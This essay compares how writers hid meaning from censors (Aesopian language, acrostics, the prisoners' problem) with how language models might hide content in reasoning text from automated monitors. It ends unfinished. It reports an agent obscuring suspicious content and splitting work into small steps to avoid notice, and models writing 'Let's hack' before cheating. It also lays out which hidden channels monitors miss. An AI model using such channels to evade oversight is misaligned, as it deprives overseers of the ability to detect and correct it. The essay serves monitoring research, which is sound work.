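# How people have hidden meaning from censors, and what it shows about hidden content in language model output

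## Censors, monitors and hidden messages

People writing under censorship have long used text that means one thing to the censor and another to the reader they hope to reach. They have used fables, puns, the first letters of lines, ordinary-looking family letters and silence. Developers of language models, which are programs trained to write by predicting text one small piece at a time, now have a similar concern. They use automated monitors to check what the models write, including the working that comes before an answer, but a monitor is of limited use if the text can carry a second meaning that it misses. Experiments can test whether models can write this way. The human cases are older and much better documented, and they show how hiding meaning works in practice and how it fails.

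A state censor looking for dissent and a monitor looking for sabotage have very different purposes, but both stand between a writer and a reader and can block messages.

### Steganography and encryption

Encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders, but they can still see that it was sent. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, give the example of an encrypted email between a known drug dealer and somebody the police do not yet suspect. Even though the police cannot read the email, it gives them reason to suspect the second person.

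Steganography, from Greek words meaning "covered writing", is the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists. Herodotus tells of Demaratus, a Greek at the Persian court, who wanted to warn Sparta that Xerxes was about to invade. He took the wax off a writing tablet, wrote on the wood underneath and put fresh wax on top. The tablet looked blank to the customs men, and the recipient nearly missed the message too. When a message is hidden in other writing, the innocent-looking text that carries it is called the cover text.

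In their survey, Petitcolas and colleagues apply a rule from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which is to assume that the opponent knows the method and rely only on a secret key for security. By this standard, a steganographic system is secure if an opponent who understands it but lacks the key can find no evidence that anyone has communicated, or even grounds for suspicion. Few historical methods come close to meeting this standard, and Petitcolas and colleagues attribute the success of early schemes, such as acrostics (messages in first letters) and letters coded as musical notes, to luck. That is a little harsh, since many of the people who used these schemes only needed to get a message past one reader once.

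### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described what became the standard model of hidden communication. Two accomplices in separate cells need to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden passes on a letter only if he can read all of it and finds it harmless. He allows the letters because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forgery. If they wrote in cipher, he would end the correspondence. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* names the prisoners Alice and Bob and the warden Willy, and in its version any sign of encryption puts both prisoners in solitary confinement. The prisoners accept the warden's terms, write letters whose text is entirely harmless, and agree on the plan through some feature of the letters that he does not recognize as a message.

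That feature can be very slight. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) supposed that each permitted message had two equally valid coded forms, which the warden would decode to the same harmless text. The sender uses one form to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The warden correctly concludes that the text hides nothing, because the information lies in which form the sender chose. Simmons had in mind the sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms treaties. The host country needed to be sure that the sensors reported the agreed facts, such as the number of missiles, and nothing else, such as their locations.

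Ordinary prose is full of interchangeable wordings. "Can" and "is able to" mean the same thing in many sentences, and a free choice between two wordings carries one bit of information. A text with twenty such choices has 2²⁰ versions, a little over a million, all with the same apparent meaning. Its capacity, the most hidden information it can hold, is therefore 20 bits. Picking one letter from a 26-letter alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so twenty choices are enough to spell a four-letter word.

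Four letters can't describe an escape route, but if Alice and Bob worked out two plans before their arrest, one bit is enough to choose between them. Most of the meaning is then in their shared context, which is whatever the sender and intended reader have and the censor lacks, such as a key, a memory or sometimes a whole culture. Very little of this context may need to be secret. Anderson showed that Alice can send Bob a hidden message without any prior secret between them if Bob has a public key, a published key that anyone can use to encrypt messages only he can decrypt. But Bob then has to try to decrypt every letter he sees.

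The warden described so far, whom Anderson calls passive, only reads letters and decides whether to deliver them. An active warden also changes them, as wartime postal censors did when they reworded telegrams. The active warden's natural tool against messages hidden in writing is paraphrasing, which changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. If a hidden message depends on the choice between "can" and "is able to", paraphrasing the letter destroys the message even if the warden never finds it.

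According to Anderson's analysis, an active warden can block the hidden channel completely if he understands the letters at least as well as the prisoners do and can cleanly separate the hidden part from the visible part. If the two parts can't be cleanly separated, he can alter the letter only so much before spoiling it, and some of the hidden message may still get through at a lower rate.

### Reasoning text and monitors

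A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. At many steps several tokens would work about equally well, so a page of model output contains many free choices of the kind the prisoners needed.

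Current reasoning models write out their working, called reasoning text or chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why models need this text to carry out long reasoning. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A late layer's result can return to an early layer only through a token that the model writes down and then reads back. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory, like the figures written down in long division.

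Developers who want to know what a model is doing are fortunate that it has to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks. It also tends to do so on easier tasks, but Korbak and colleagues consider that tendency a less reliable basis for monitoring. Training helps too, because developers reward reasoning models mainly for good final answers and put little direct pressure on the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

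A monitor is a person or program that reads a model's output to catch unwanted behaviour. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's research body on AI risks, defines a system's monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well an overseer can tell what the system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitoring is most needed for agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that could read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions.

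None of this guarantees that the text is an accurate record of the model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn to give tokens private meanings that nobody else can decode. They think current models mostly do not, because early training on human writing leaves them with a strong tendency to use words as people do. They also acknowledge that the visible reasoning on a hard task might be harmless while the incriminating part is hidden. In AISI's tests of new systems before release, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make models monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

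### Three kinds of censor

The human reader is the oldest kind of censor and reads for meaning. Someone who knows something of the world can tell that a letter about an uncle's health has too many numbers in it, or that the lion in a fable resembles the king. Writers often give themselves away to such a reader because a text built around a hidden message is hard to write and tends to sound odd, as Petitcolas and colleagues observe of letters home from prisoners of war. But someone reading for meaning easily misses patterns of letters or spacing. A human censor also has limited time and needs to know the culture well enough to catch an allusion.

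A program can check large volumes of writing against a list of forbidden words, blocking or flagging every exact match, including innocent uses. Because it compares spelling without regard to meaning, writers can get past it with a homophone, a word that sounds the same but is spelled differently, until someone adds that word to the list.

A language model can grasp some of the meaning a human reader would, and it works as fast as a word list. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a database of 133,000 examples meant for such a system. They included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting money from entrepreneurs. Such texts need not contain any banned word. Word lists handle satire worst, and *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) reports that political satire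 was also among the system's targets.

What this censor misses depends a good deal on its training data. Users keep inventing homophones, euphemisms and cultural references, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, notes that when repression keeps people quiet, there are fewer examples of dissent to train on. Posts from foreign platforms are a poor substitute because, the institute adds, the coded speech on Weibo or WeChat may look quite different.

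Monitors of AI systems belong to this last kind, and their blind spots matter more because people read so little of the traffic themselves. IT Brief UK reported on a March 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that the monitor in its standard internal coding set-up receives the whole conversation, including reasoning text and tool use, but passes only apparent problems on to humans. People therefore don't normally see what it doesn't flag. Research described in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) suggests that monitoring can fail in the cases where the reasoning is the main clue.

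Developers can look inside the model that produces a text, which no postal censor could do with a letter writer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of checks that begin with probes of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it works. The later layers are a model-based reviewer, further automated investigation and then a human response. The study of these internal numbers is called interpretability, and it offers a way to catch hidden content without relying on the wording.

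### Four questions for every case

We can compare a Russian fable with a model's arithmetic by asking four questions about each. The first is what carries the meaning. It could be the sound of a word, the first letters of successive lines, a choice between synonyms, a plot, or the absence of something the reader expected. The answer largely determines which kind of censor might notice the hidden meaning.

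Hidden messages also depend on what the intended reader already knows. A key is easy to keep from a censor, but shared cultural knowledge is harder to protect because a censor who grew up with the same poems as the author may also understand an allusion to them.

Capacity measures how much a hidden message can hold, but the number of bits can mislead about the message's importance, as the single bit that chose between two escape plans showed. Hidden messages also differ in whether they survive rewriting. A fable keeps its second meaning in translation because that meaning is in the plot, while an acrostic is damaged as soon as an editor changes the first word of one line. There seems to be a trade-off between surviving paraphrase and avoiding notice. Meaning that survives paraphrase generally lies in the sense of the text, where an attentive reader might find it, while meaning that depends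 on exact wording is harder to notice but much easier to destroy.

### Motive and audience

Alice and Bob want to escape, and each knows that the other is reading. Nearly all the human writers in the later cases also had a reason to hide something and an audience in mind. A language model may have neither, so the comparison with human writers is uncertain.

If a model hid a message in its reasoning text, the reader could be another model, a second copy of the same model, or the model itself a few hundred tokens later. In the last case, sender and reader would share everything, which no two human correspondents ever have. A monitor might also be unable to understand reasoning text that contains no message for anyone. Korbak and colleagues note that training which rewards only the final answer can let a model's reasoning drift away from legible English.

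Motive is no easier to establish. In one incident from OpenAI's March disclosure, an agent tried to obscure suspicious content and split a piece of work into small steps so that no single step looked alarming. It later switched to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour, though a human employee who did the same would seem to have something to hide. After OpenAI changed the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The instructions evidently explain part of the behaviour, but it is unclear what explains the rest.

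Models' ability to hide their reasoning is easier to measure, and it appears to be growing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over their reasoning text, which would make deliberate concealment difficult. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-written data can both increase that control. Better base models and some design changes also let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their reasoning text.

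Reasoning that a model never writes down is a different problem from reasoning that it disguises. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. Gibberish scores poorly on legibility, but a well-made steganographic text would score well, since it has to read smoothly to hide its message. It would score poorly on coverage, because the visible steps would not account for the answer.

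## Aesopian language in Russian literature

Russians call writing that hides a political meaning from censors "Aesopian language", after Aesop, the Greek teller of animal fables. Most accounts credit the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin with bringing the phrase into use in the 1860s. He found the practice draining and almost unseemly, but insisted that it made his intentions public rather than obscuring them. Lenin cursed Aesopian language as a form of slavery but still used it. He wrote *Imperialism* in 1916 with the tsar's censors in mind, and discussed Japan's rule over Korea when he meant Russia's rule over Finland and Poland.

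*On the Beneficence of Censorship* (Loseff, 1984) set out the first general theory of Aesopian language. Lev Loseff had written this way himself in Leningrad before he emigrated in 1976.

A single detail can make a text Aesopian. Nikolai Nekrasov wrote a poem in which he expects to die before he sees his country free, and put the date 1861 under it. The tsar emancipated the serfs that year, and the liberal press was celebrating. Loseff observes that the poem would have been a conventional lament if it had been dated 1860, but the date 1861 let readers take it to mean that the reform had brought no freedom.

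Soviet writers inherited the practice and faced many more layers of control. A manuscript had to get through the author's self-censorship, discussion among fellow writers, an editor, an editorial committee and several state bodies, and the Party could intervene at any stage. Loseff once had to ask the Ministry of the Fishing Trade to approve a children's story because it mentioned that the hero's father fished in the North Atlantic.

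### Screens and markers

Loseff's theory involves an author, a censor and a reader. His ideal censor knows which statements the state forbids and strikes them out wherever he finds them, without reading the work as literature. He cuts them even from the speech of a character whose views the author may not share. The author knows the rules too and replaces direct statements with hints.

A hint needs a screen, which hides the second meaning from the censor, and a marker, which draws the reader's attention to that meaning. Loseff defines both by what they do, so a plot, a title or one out-of-place word can serve as either, or sometimes both.

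A whole genre could serve as a screen, hiding a story's real subject or audience from the censor. An author could set a story in the distant past or abroad, present it as a translation, or publish it as a children's story though it was meant for adults. *Satyricon*, a popular humour magazine of the early twentieth century, ran so many stories about Persia that its regular readers understood Persia to mean Russia.

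In Naum Korzhavin's poem about Ivan Kalita, a fourteenth-century prince, the phrase "historically progressive" is a very plain marker. Korzhavin calls the prince ugly and base in suitably old-fashioned words, then says his life proved "historically progressive". Historians writing under Stalin used that phrase to excuse the cruelties of Ivan the Terrible. A reader who noticed how out of place it was in a medieval portrait would think of Stalin.

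### Forbidden meaning disguised as bad writing

Loseff uses the idea of noise from information theory, the mathematical study of communication, to explain how a marker gets past a censor who is reading closely. Noise is anything that disrupts a message in transit, such as static on a telephone line. Readers also expect some noise in books, such as clumsy phrasing and details that serve no purpose. A political censor has no reason to remove it, because judging the quality of writing is the job of critics.

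In a simplified version of Loseff's notation, a manuscript consists of permitted content P, forbidden content F and noise N. The censor removes F, leaving P + N. To get F to the reader, the author has to make it look like part of N. The censor then takes an odd word or a digression for poor craftsmanship, while the reader takes it for a signal. In the extreme case, the reader treats everything the censor approved of as padding and attends only to the apparent mistakes. An author can hide only a limited amount this way, because a text made up entirely of oddities would make the censor suspicious.

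The critic Arkady Belinkov came close to that limit. His *Yury Tynyanov*, which the censors passed in two editions, looks like a study of a Soviet novelist and scholar, but Loseff reads it as a long essay on despotism. The censors apparently saw nothing worse in it than a style too chatty for literary history. In one passage Belinkov attacks an unnamed "ex-writer" as a "Vendean" and a *drabant*, a Cossack officer's orderly. Both words point to Mikhail Sholokhov, the regime's favourite novelist, who had made the Don Cossack revolt famous. That revolt was known as the "Cossack Vendée", after a centre of resistance to the French Revolution. Neither word appeared in the standard Soviet dictionaries, and Belinkov had correctly guessed that his censors would not know them.

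### A poem about 1572

Loseff's fullest short example is "Saint Bartholomew's Night" by Bella Akhmadulina, a Soviet poet who began publishing after Stalin's death. On the surface, the poem is about the massacre of the Huguenots, or French Protestants, in August 1572. Akhmadulina imagines a baby born near the killing, whose first breath is air that belonged to the dead. Both hangman and victim corrupt the child as he sleeps. The speaker ends by dismissing the massacre as a trifle in which only thirty thousand Huguenots died.

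The screen is the whole French plot. The markers are mostly small word choices. Akhmadulina calls the dead "executed", which fits the victims of Stalin's police better than those of 1572, most of whom a mob slaughtered without any formalities. The baby's air is "confiscated". The adjective she uses for a cut throat is unusual in that sense and has legal associations in Russian. She addresses her own readers as "good people", and her joke about thirty thousand dead invites comparison with the millions who died under Stalin. The title is both a screen and a marker, since it points a censor to France and reminds other readers that Russians use the phrase for any political massacre.

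Loseff summarizes the poem's hidden meaning as a claim that people born into a society built on coercion are doomed to moral corruption from birth. The surface meaning also has to make sense, so Akhmadulina doesn't mention labour camps or three-man tribunals, which would be out of place in sixteenth-century Paris. A foreigner who knew nothing of Stalin could read the poem as a meditation on childhood and cruelty without being puzzled for long. Each marker has an innocent explanation that she could have given if asked.

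### What the reader already knew

In 1971 the journal *Novy mir* printed a poem by Yevgeny Markin about a lonely buoy keeper who has a bad reputation and spends his life warning ships of danger. Passing sailors greet him as "Isaich". Friends of Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom the authorities were then vilifying, called him by this short form of his patronymic. Readers who recognized the name probably sympathized with Solzhenitsyn already, and a censor who recognized it would have learned only that Markin sympathized with him too.

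Loseff concludes from cases like this that Aesopian literature tells its readers nothing new, and that they enjoy it as a victory over authority, much as a circus audience enjoys watching a tightrope walker. This seems too strong, since many of Akhmadulina's readers knew about the terror but had not drawn her conclusion about the children who grew up in it. But he is right that readers have to supply most of the content, and that an allusion fails if they don't already know what it refers to.

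Outside literature, the same devices can convey specific information. In a telephone call that Loseff reconstructs, one friend is bored and asks for something to read, and the other offers Gorky's story "Old Man Arkhip and Lyonka". Every educated Russian had read it, so the offer makes sense only if "Arkhip" refers to *The Gulag Archipelago*, Solzhenitsyn's banned history of the camps. If the two friends knew of four forbidden books in circulation, the hint conveyed two bits, enough to pick one of the four, and they already knew the rest of the message before the call.

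### Whether the censors noticed

Belinkov's censors missed his insult because they lacked the vocabulary. Other censors probably understood the hidden meaning and let the text through, sometimes because the rules required it. The tsarist code of 1826 was so strict that people said a censor could find revolution in the Lord's Prayer. Its replacement in 1828 required censors to take words at face value and forbade them to look for a worse meaning. Soviet directives moved steadily away from that rule, toward having censors look for hidden meanings.

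Soviet censorship also depended on people with mixed loyalties. Loseff estimates that ordinary editors did ninety per cent of the censor's work, and says that they often cared about their authors' interests. Later historians have studied this in the archives. *Approve, Ban or Enforce Compliance* (2025), the introduction to a collection of studies on Russian censorship, reports Maria Mayofis's finding that internal reviewers at publishing houses in the 1950s and 1960s could use their reports either to protect a controversial manuscript or to block it.

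It is harder to establish what senior officials understood. *Звездочки в Сатурне* ("Stars in Saturn"; Colombo, 2025) discusses the television serial *Seventeen Moments of Spring*, about a Soviet spy in Nazi Berlin. The KGB sponsored the serial, and viewers enjoyed recognizing their own bureaucracy in the German one. The historian Stephen Lovell supposes that the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, would have hated this reading if it had occurred to him. Colombo doubts that Andropov could have missed it, and thinks he may have found it acceptable.

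In support, he cites a song by Vladimir Vysotsky in which an official summons the singer to perform "Wolf Hunt", an obvious allegory, and exclaims that it is about all of them. The singer expects trouble, but instead more important people phone, wanting to hear it. A comic song is weak evidence of how real officials behaved. There is better evidence that the leadership could recognise disguised criticism when it chose to look for it. In 1966, the critic Vladimir Kardin attacked the official legends of Soviet history in what looked like a survey of recent books, and the Party's general secretary raised the article at a Politburo meeting.

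Censors missed some hints and tolerated others, and nobody knows in what proportion. One reason to tolerate a hint is that a censor who objects to it has to state the hidden meaning himself. Russian Life's *Endless February* (2023) gives a current example, in which an official who complains about an anti-war story with invented place names invites the question of why he thinks the aggressor is Russia.

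### Whether the hints served the state

If officials saw the hints and tolerated them, the state may have benefited. Colombo bases this argument on Václav Havel's account of late communism, in which the system needed people only to act as if they believed its slogans. A writer who hints and a reader who enjoys the hint both accept that nobody will say the thing openly. Solzhenitsyn wanted the whole truth or nothing, and thought that truth slipped in as an aside or a passing phrase became another lie.

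The Soviet state also used Aesopian language. At a televised government concert in November 1975, when many Soviet Jews were trying to emigrate, the Jewish singer Iosif Kobzon performed a half-forgotten song about birds that fly abroad while the singer stays at home. The cameras showed the country's leaders applauding. According to Loseff, millions of viewers immediately took this to mean that loyal Jews could do well in the Soviet Union.

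Colombo argues that Aesopian writing was mainly a criticism of official language rather than a way to smuggle information, and he rejects the view that it simply served those in power. He also admits that the theory of a complicit state fits the Brezhnev years much better than Stalin's time, when it is hard to imagine the authorities encouraging hints. Even for the Brezhnev years, the argument for complicity shows only that the state could tolerate Aesopian writing, not that the state benefited from it. Censors kept cutting texts, which suggests that many officials saw no such benefit.

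### Blank placards and fairy tales since 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police in Rostov-on-Don detained a young woman for holding a blank placard in the street. Everyone knew what it meant. Other protesters drew eight asterisks, one for each letter of the Russian for "no to war". The anthropologist Alexandra Arkhipova calls this "meta-Aesopian" language, because the code is so simple that the police can read it too. Protesters use it to show everyone on the street that they cannot speak freely. It offers them little protection. Police arrested and beat Darya Ivanova for putting up notices about a lost dog called Mir, the Russian word for "peace".

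More traditional screens have done better. In August 2022 a Moscow gallery showed paintings of ghostly figures fighting and sheltering, with notes explaining that the artist had begun the series in 2020 after a trip to the North Pole. The title, "Black Calendar", was the marker. "February" had become a common substitute for the word "war", and opponents of the invasion talked of living in a February that would not end. A children's book from the publisher Samokat, *Sit and Watch*, used the same marker. Its narrator is a little girl stuck in an endless February, under bombardment in a country with made-up place names.

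Asya Demishkevich used the fairy tale form. Her play *Once a Boy, Twice a Boy* (2023) reached the final of Lubimovka, a drama festival that had left Russia in protest at the war. She stayed in Russia, expanded the play into a short novel and published it legally in Moscow in 2024. Katarzyna Syska's *Między cenzurą a subwersją* ("Between Censorship and Subversion", 2026) treats the folk-tale form as a screen in Loseff's sense. In the story, a wicked stepmother sends thirteen-year-old Andrei to the army, where an unseen command orders the recruits to tell stories about war every evening. One recruit tells of a basketball player who now aims at people and comes across a dead woman with red nail polish. Syska connects her with the photograph of a murdered woman's hand in Bucha that was seen around the world in April 2022. The commander praises a soldier's death as better than dying of drink,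 in words close to those Vladimir Putin had used to soldiers' mothers.

The fairy tale cannot have hidden much from attentive readers, since independent reviewers openly called the book anti-war. But it may have given Demishkevich and her publisher an answer if anyone complained. Russia officially has no central censor, and Syska describes a dispersed system in which the authorities apply harsh laws selectively, often after a private citizen denounces someone. An author in this system cannot know who the censor will be, so a respectable second reading is probably more useful to her than a code nobody can break.

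### Strauss on writing between the lines

The political philosopher Leo Strauss, a German émigré in the United States, made a more general case in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1941), an essay that Strauss (1952) reprinted in a book of the same title. Strauss argues that compulsion cannot convince anyone, but it silences contradiction, and most people come to accept a statement that they hear constantly and never hear denied. He thinks a few people, however, think for themselves and will not accept official views for that reason. Persecution, in his view, cannot stop them from thinking, from telling reasonable friends what they think, or even from publishing their views, provided they can write between the lines.

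This step depends on Strauss's assumption that thoughtless people read carelessly. He imagines a historian in a totalitarian country who publishes an attack on a forbidden doctrine. Most of the book is dull and orthodox, but in the middle of a short early section the historian states the case for that doctrine in a few terse, lively sentences. A bright young reader notices them, loses patience with the official rhetoric, and on a second or third reading finds that even the order of the book's quotations adds to what those sentences said. Unlike private conversation, such a book reaches strangers, and it doesn't expose its author as plain speech would.

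A censor may also read carefully. Strauss replies partly with the Socratic idea that virtue is knowledge, so people thoughtful enough to find the hidden teaching will usually be too decent to denounce the author. Soviet experience counts against this. Editorial committees included some of the best-educated people in the system, and Loseff says they often caught heresies that others had missed. Strauss's stronger answer is that the censor has to prove a contradiction or clumsy sentence was deliberate, when even the best writers make mistakes. Loseff's account of noise relies on the same uncertainty about intent.

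But if a blunder can be a signal, a determined interpreter can find a secret doctrine in any difficult book. The Crooked Timber blog post *What was Leo Strauss up to?* (2003) complains that Strauss justified some very odd readings of the classics by treating silences and inexact repetitions as meaningful. It adds that Strauss always turns out to be the special reader the ancients supposedly had in mind.

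Strauss had set limits on the method that partly address this problem. An interpreter must begin with what the author explicitly says, and may read between the lines only where doing so makes the reading more exact. The best evidence of hidden meaning comes when an able writer, working under persecution, contradicts in passing a view he upholds everywhere else. These rules would exclude much fanciful interpretation, but they do not establish how often an author with nothing to hide would contradict himself in the same way by chance. Without that base rate, nobody can tell how much a contradiction proves.

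Soviet readers and censors could see hints that nobody had intended. Vasily Ardamatsky was a loyal journalist who had published a vicious antisemitic article in 1953. His 1963 spy novel describes a speech by Goebbels that German newspapers printed with notes such as "stormy ovation". Soviet papers printed their leaders' speeches the same way. Colombo thinks that readers trained on Aesopian texts could only have taken the passage as satire, though he doubts that Ardamatsky meant it that way.

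Film censors made a similar mistake in 1979. In a new Soviet adaptation of Sherlock Holmes, Holmes deduced that Dr Watson had served in Afghanistan, as he does in Conan Doyle's story. The Soviet leadership decided to send troops there that December, and the film-makers had to dub "the East" over "Afghanistan". The line could hardly have been an allusion to the war, since the script was written before that decision.

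### A censor that has read the same books

Belinkov fooled his censors with two words they did not know. A language model acting as a monitor would very probably know both, and might have learned from Loseff's explanation of the trick. Its training data includes the poems, the history behind them and much commentary on how writers evade censorship. If the model it watches learned from much the same text, the intended reader and the censor no longer have the cultural differences that most Aesopian writing depended on.

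A monitor may have the information it needs to understand an allusion and still miss it. A monitor instructed to look for a fixed list of dangerous actions is in much the same position as a censor under the code of 1828. Developers can correct this fault by changing the instructions. The more serious possibilities involve information that the writer has and the monitor lacks.

A monitor may miss an allusion because its training data is too old. If the data ended in 2021, the monitor would read "since February" as an ordinary date. A monitor may also lack private material that the agent has seen. An agent that has spent hours reading a company's emails could allude to an incident in them, and a monitor that saw only the agent's latest messages could not recognize the allusion. Developers can address this by showing the monitor everything the agent has seen, as OpenAI does by giving its internal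 monitor whole conversations, though this takes more computation as tasks get longer. Additional training on data the monitor never saw is harder to deal with, because the knowledge is stored in the model's internal numbers and does not appear in any transcript.

Developers could use a second copy of the writing model as the monitor. It would have the same knowledge as the first copy, but it might also have whatever tendency led the first copy to hide something. Similarly, Soviet editors who sympathized with their authors were not good censors, even though they understood the hints very well.

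The innocent explanation that protected Akhmadulina would probably protect a model less. A monitor can report an objectionable interpretation that a censor would be embarrassed to state, and a developer does not need proof that would hold up in court to look more closely at a suspicious passage. But a monitor sensitive enough to flag the date under Nekrasov's poem would also flag many harmless dates, and somebody would have to check them.

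Allusion also works poorly for sending information the reader does not already have. Two copies of a model could use it to choose between options both knew about, as Loseff's friends did on the telephone. But even if the hint survived a paraphrase, it could not convey a new password or a set of measurements unless the models added some other code. Allusion would be even less useful to a model trying to hide its reasoning, because the intermediate results of a calculation are new even to the model that writes them.

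## Acrostics in official print

An acrostic spells out its message in letters at fixed positions, so unlike an allusion, it can tell readers something new if they know where to look. The message is usually in the first letters of lines, but writers have also used the first letters of sentences or paragraphs, the last letters of lines, and diagonals.

Writers have hidden acrostics in the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper and, apparently, in a letter from the governor of California. The Chinese writer later explained how he did it. The governor's office said its acrostic was a coincidence, and the dispute over that claim shows how hard it is to tell a hidden message from an accident.

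### A diagonal in the People's Daily

On 20 March 1991 the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed an eight-line poem called "Lantern Festival" on its second page. An east wind hurries on the peach and plum trees, a hawk spreads its wings, a traveller climbs a tower and thinks of home, and the speaker vows to serve his country. According to a notice in the German journal *China aktuell*, *Auslandsausgabe der "Volkszeitung" druckte Gedicht mit Rücktrittsforderung an Li Peng*, the poem looked at first sight like a declaration of love for China. But the diagonal from the last character of the first line to the first character of the seventh read "Li Peng step down, pacify the people's anger". Li Peng was the premier, and many Chinese blamed him for the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

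The poet was an engineering student in Los Angeles who used the pen name Zhu Haihong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Poem With Hidden Protest Gladdens Chinese Dissidents*, he said he wrote the poem as a joke, to cheer up friends who had spent months discussing the crackdown and felt they could do nothing. He chose a Tang dynasty verse form with eight lines of seven characters each, so a seven-character message fits exactly across the first seven lines. The hardest part was fitting in the premier's name. *Li* also means "plum", so Zhu ended the first line with fruit trees. *Peng* is a mythical bird that in some phrases suggests a bright future, and in the second line a hawk unfolds a bright future.

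The seven Chinese characters on the diagonal made a whole sentence, while seven English letters can spell only a word or two. If a writer picks each character from 3,000 common ones, seven characters can carry about 81 bits, compared with 33 bits for seven letters.

Zhu mailed the poem to Beijing in the spring of 1990 and forgot about it. The newspaper printed it a year later, a week before the National People's Congress met. The overseas edition was hard to find in China, but copies of the poem soon appeared all over Beijing, and the State Security Ministry opened an investigation. Li Peng told a press conference that it was "a small matter, not worth considering". Zhu later heard rumours that the newspaper had investigated an editor and a reporter and possibly fired them, and he felt guilty.

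Any editor could have checked the diagonal in a few seconds, and Chinese has a name for such poems, "inlaid-character" poems, but nobody at the newspaper seems to have thought to look. Akhmadulina could have given an innocent interpretation of her word choices, but a writer caught with an acrostic can only say that it happened by chance. Once a reader had pointed out the diagonal, nobody could explain it away.

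Some readers also found a message that was not there. Chinese students in the United States debated whether the poet's pen name meant "roiling sea of blood" or "the pig is still in power". Zhu said he had meant nothing by the name.

More recent Russian acrostics were not meant to stay secret for long. *AcrosticSleuth* (Fedchin, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) cites the film director Kirill Serebrennikov, whose final speech at his 2020 trial contained an acrostic reading "I have no regrets. I am sorry for you". In 2023 the scholar Ilya Lemeshkin published a paper in a government-funded journal with an acrostic calling for "Putler", a blend of Putin and Hitler, to die. The acrostic also included "No to war" and his initials. He revealed it right after publication, and the paper disappeared from the journal's website. The two messages are 26 and 22 letters long in Russian, far too long to be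 coincidences.

### The governor's veto letter

In October 2009 Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor of California, vetoed a bill to help the Port of San Francisco redevelop a former shipyard. Both houses had passed it unanimously. The bill's sponsor, the Democratic assemblyman Tom Ammiano, had heckled the governor at a party fundraiser a few days before, according to CBS News' *Schwarzenegger's Vulgar Veto Message*. In the veto letter, Schwarzenegger complained that the Legislature kept sending unnecessary bills while it "just kicks the can down the alley" on water, prisons and health care. In the body of the letter, the first letters of the four lines in the first paragraph spelled "fuck", and those of the three lines in the second spelled "you".

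The governor's spokesman, Aaron McLear, said, "My goodness. What a coincidence." He suggested that something like this was bound to happen with so many vetoes, and noted that earlier letters had spelled "poet" and "soap".

In *The Governor, or the Devil*, an article for a wordplay journal, Puder made the best case for believing him. The letter was addressed to the whole Assembly, including its Republicans. The language is natural, which is hard to achieve in an acrostic when most of the letters have to come from words in the middle of sentences. "Kicks the can" was a favourite expression of the governor's. And if a secretary had typed the text in Microsoft Word 2003 with the default margins and 12-point type, the lines would have broken in exactly those places automatically.

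Language Log's *The Gubernator's acrostic mischief* called the acrostic clearly intentional but praised how smoothly the letter read. One commenter thought the colloquial "kicks the can" and the two uses of "unnecessary" revealed the intent.

The governor's other letters make "unnecessary" look much less suspicious. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2009) printed well over a hundred of his veto messages, and dozens of them call a bill unnecessary. One of the others ends almost as Ammiano's letter does, but with "I do not believe it is necessary to sign this bill" instead of "I believe it is unnecessary to sign this measure". The difference could be trivial, or the writer could have chosen "unnecessary" because the acrostic needed a line starting with U.

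The *Assembly Journal* also shows how fragile the message was. It reprinted Ammiano's letter with the same wording but in a different column width, so the lines there begin with F, O, W, A, T, Y, R, C and T. The printer destroyed the hidden message, as an active warden would, but presumably without noticing it.

A year later the governor signed a nearly identical bill from Ammiano. *Schwarzenegger to Ammiano* (Goldmacher, 2010) reproduced the signing message, in which the first letters of thirteen lines spell "You are welcome", again with one word per paragraph. Puder had asked how likely it was that a politician's staff would include somebody skilled at this rare kind of wordplay, and the governor's staff evidently did, at least by October 2010. This makes the earlier denial harder to believe but doesn't refute it, since the first acrostic could have been a real coincidence and the staff,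 after a year of jokes about it, might have decided to write one deliberately.

### The odds of a coincidence

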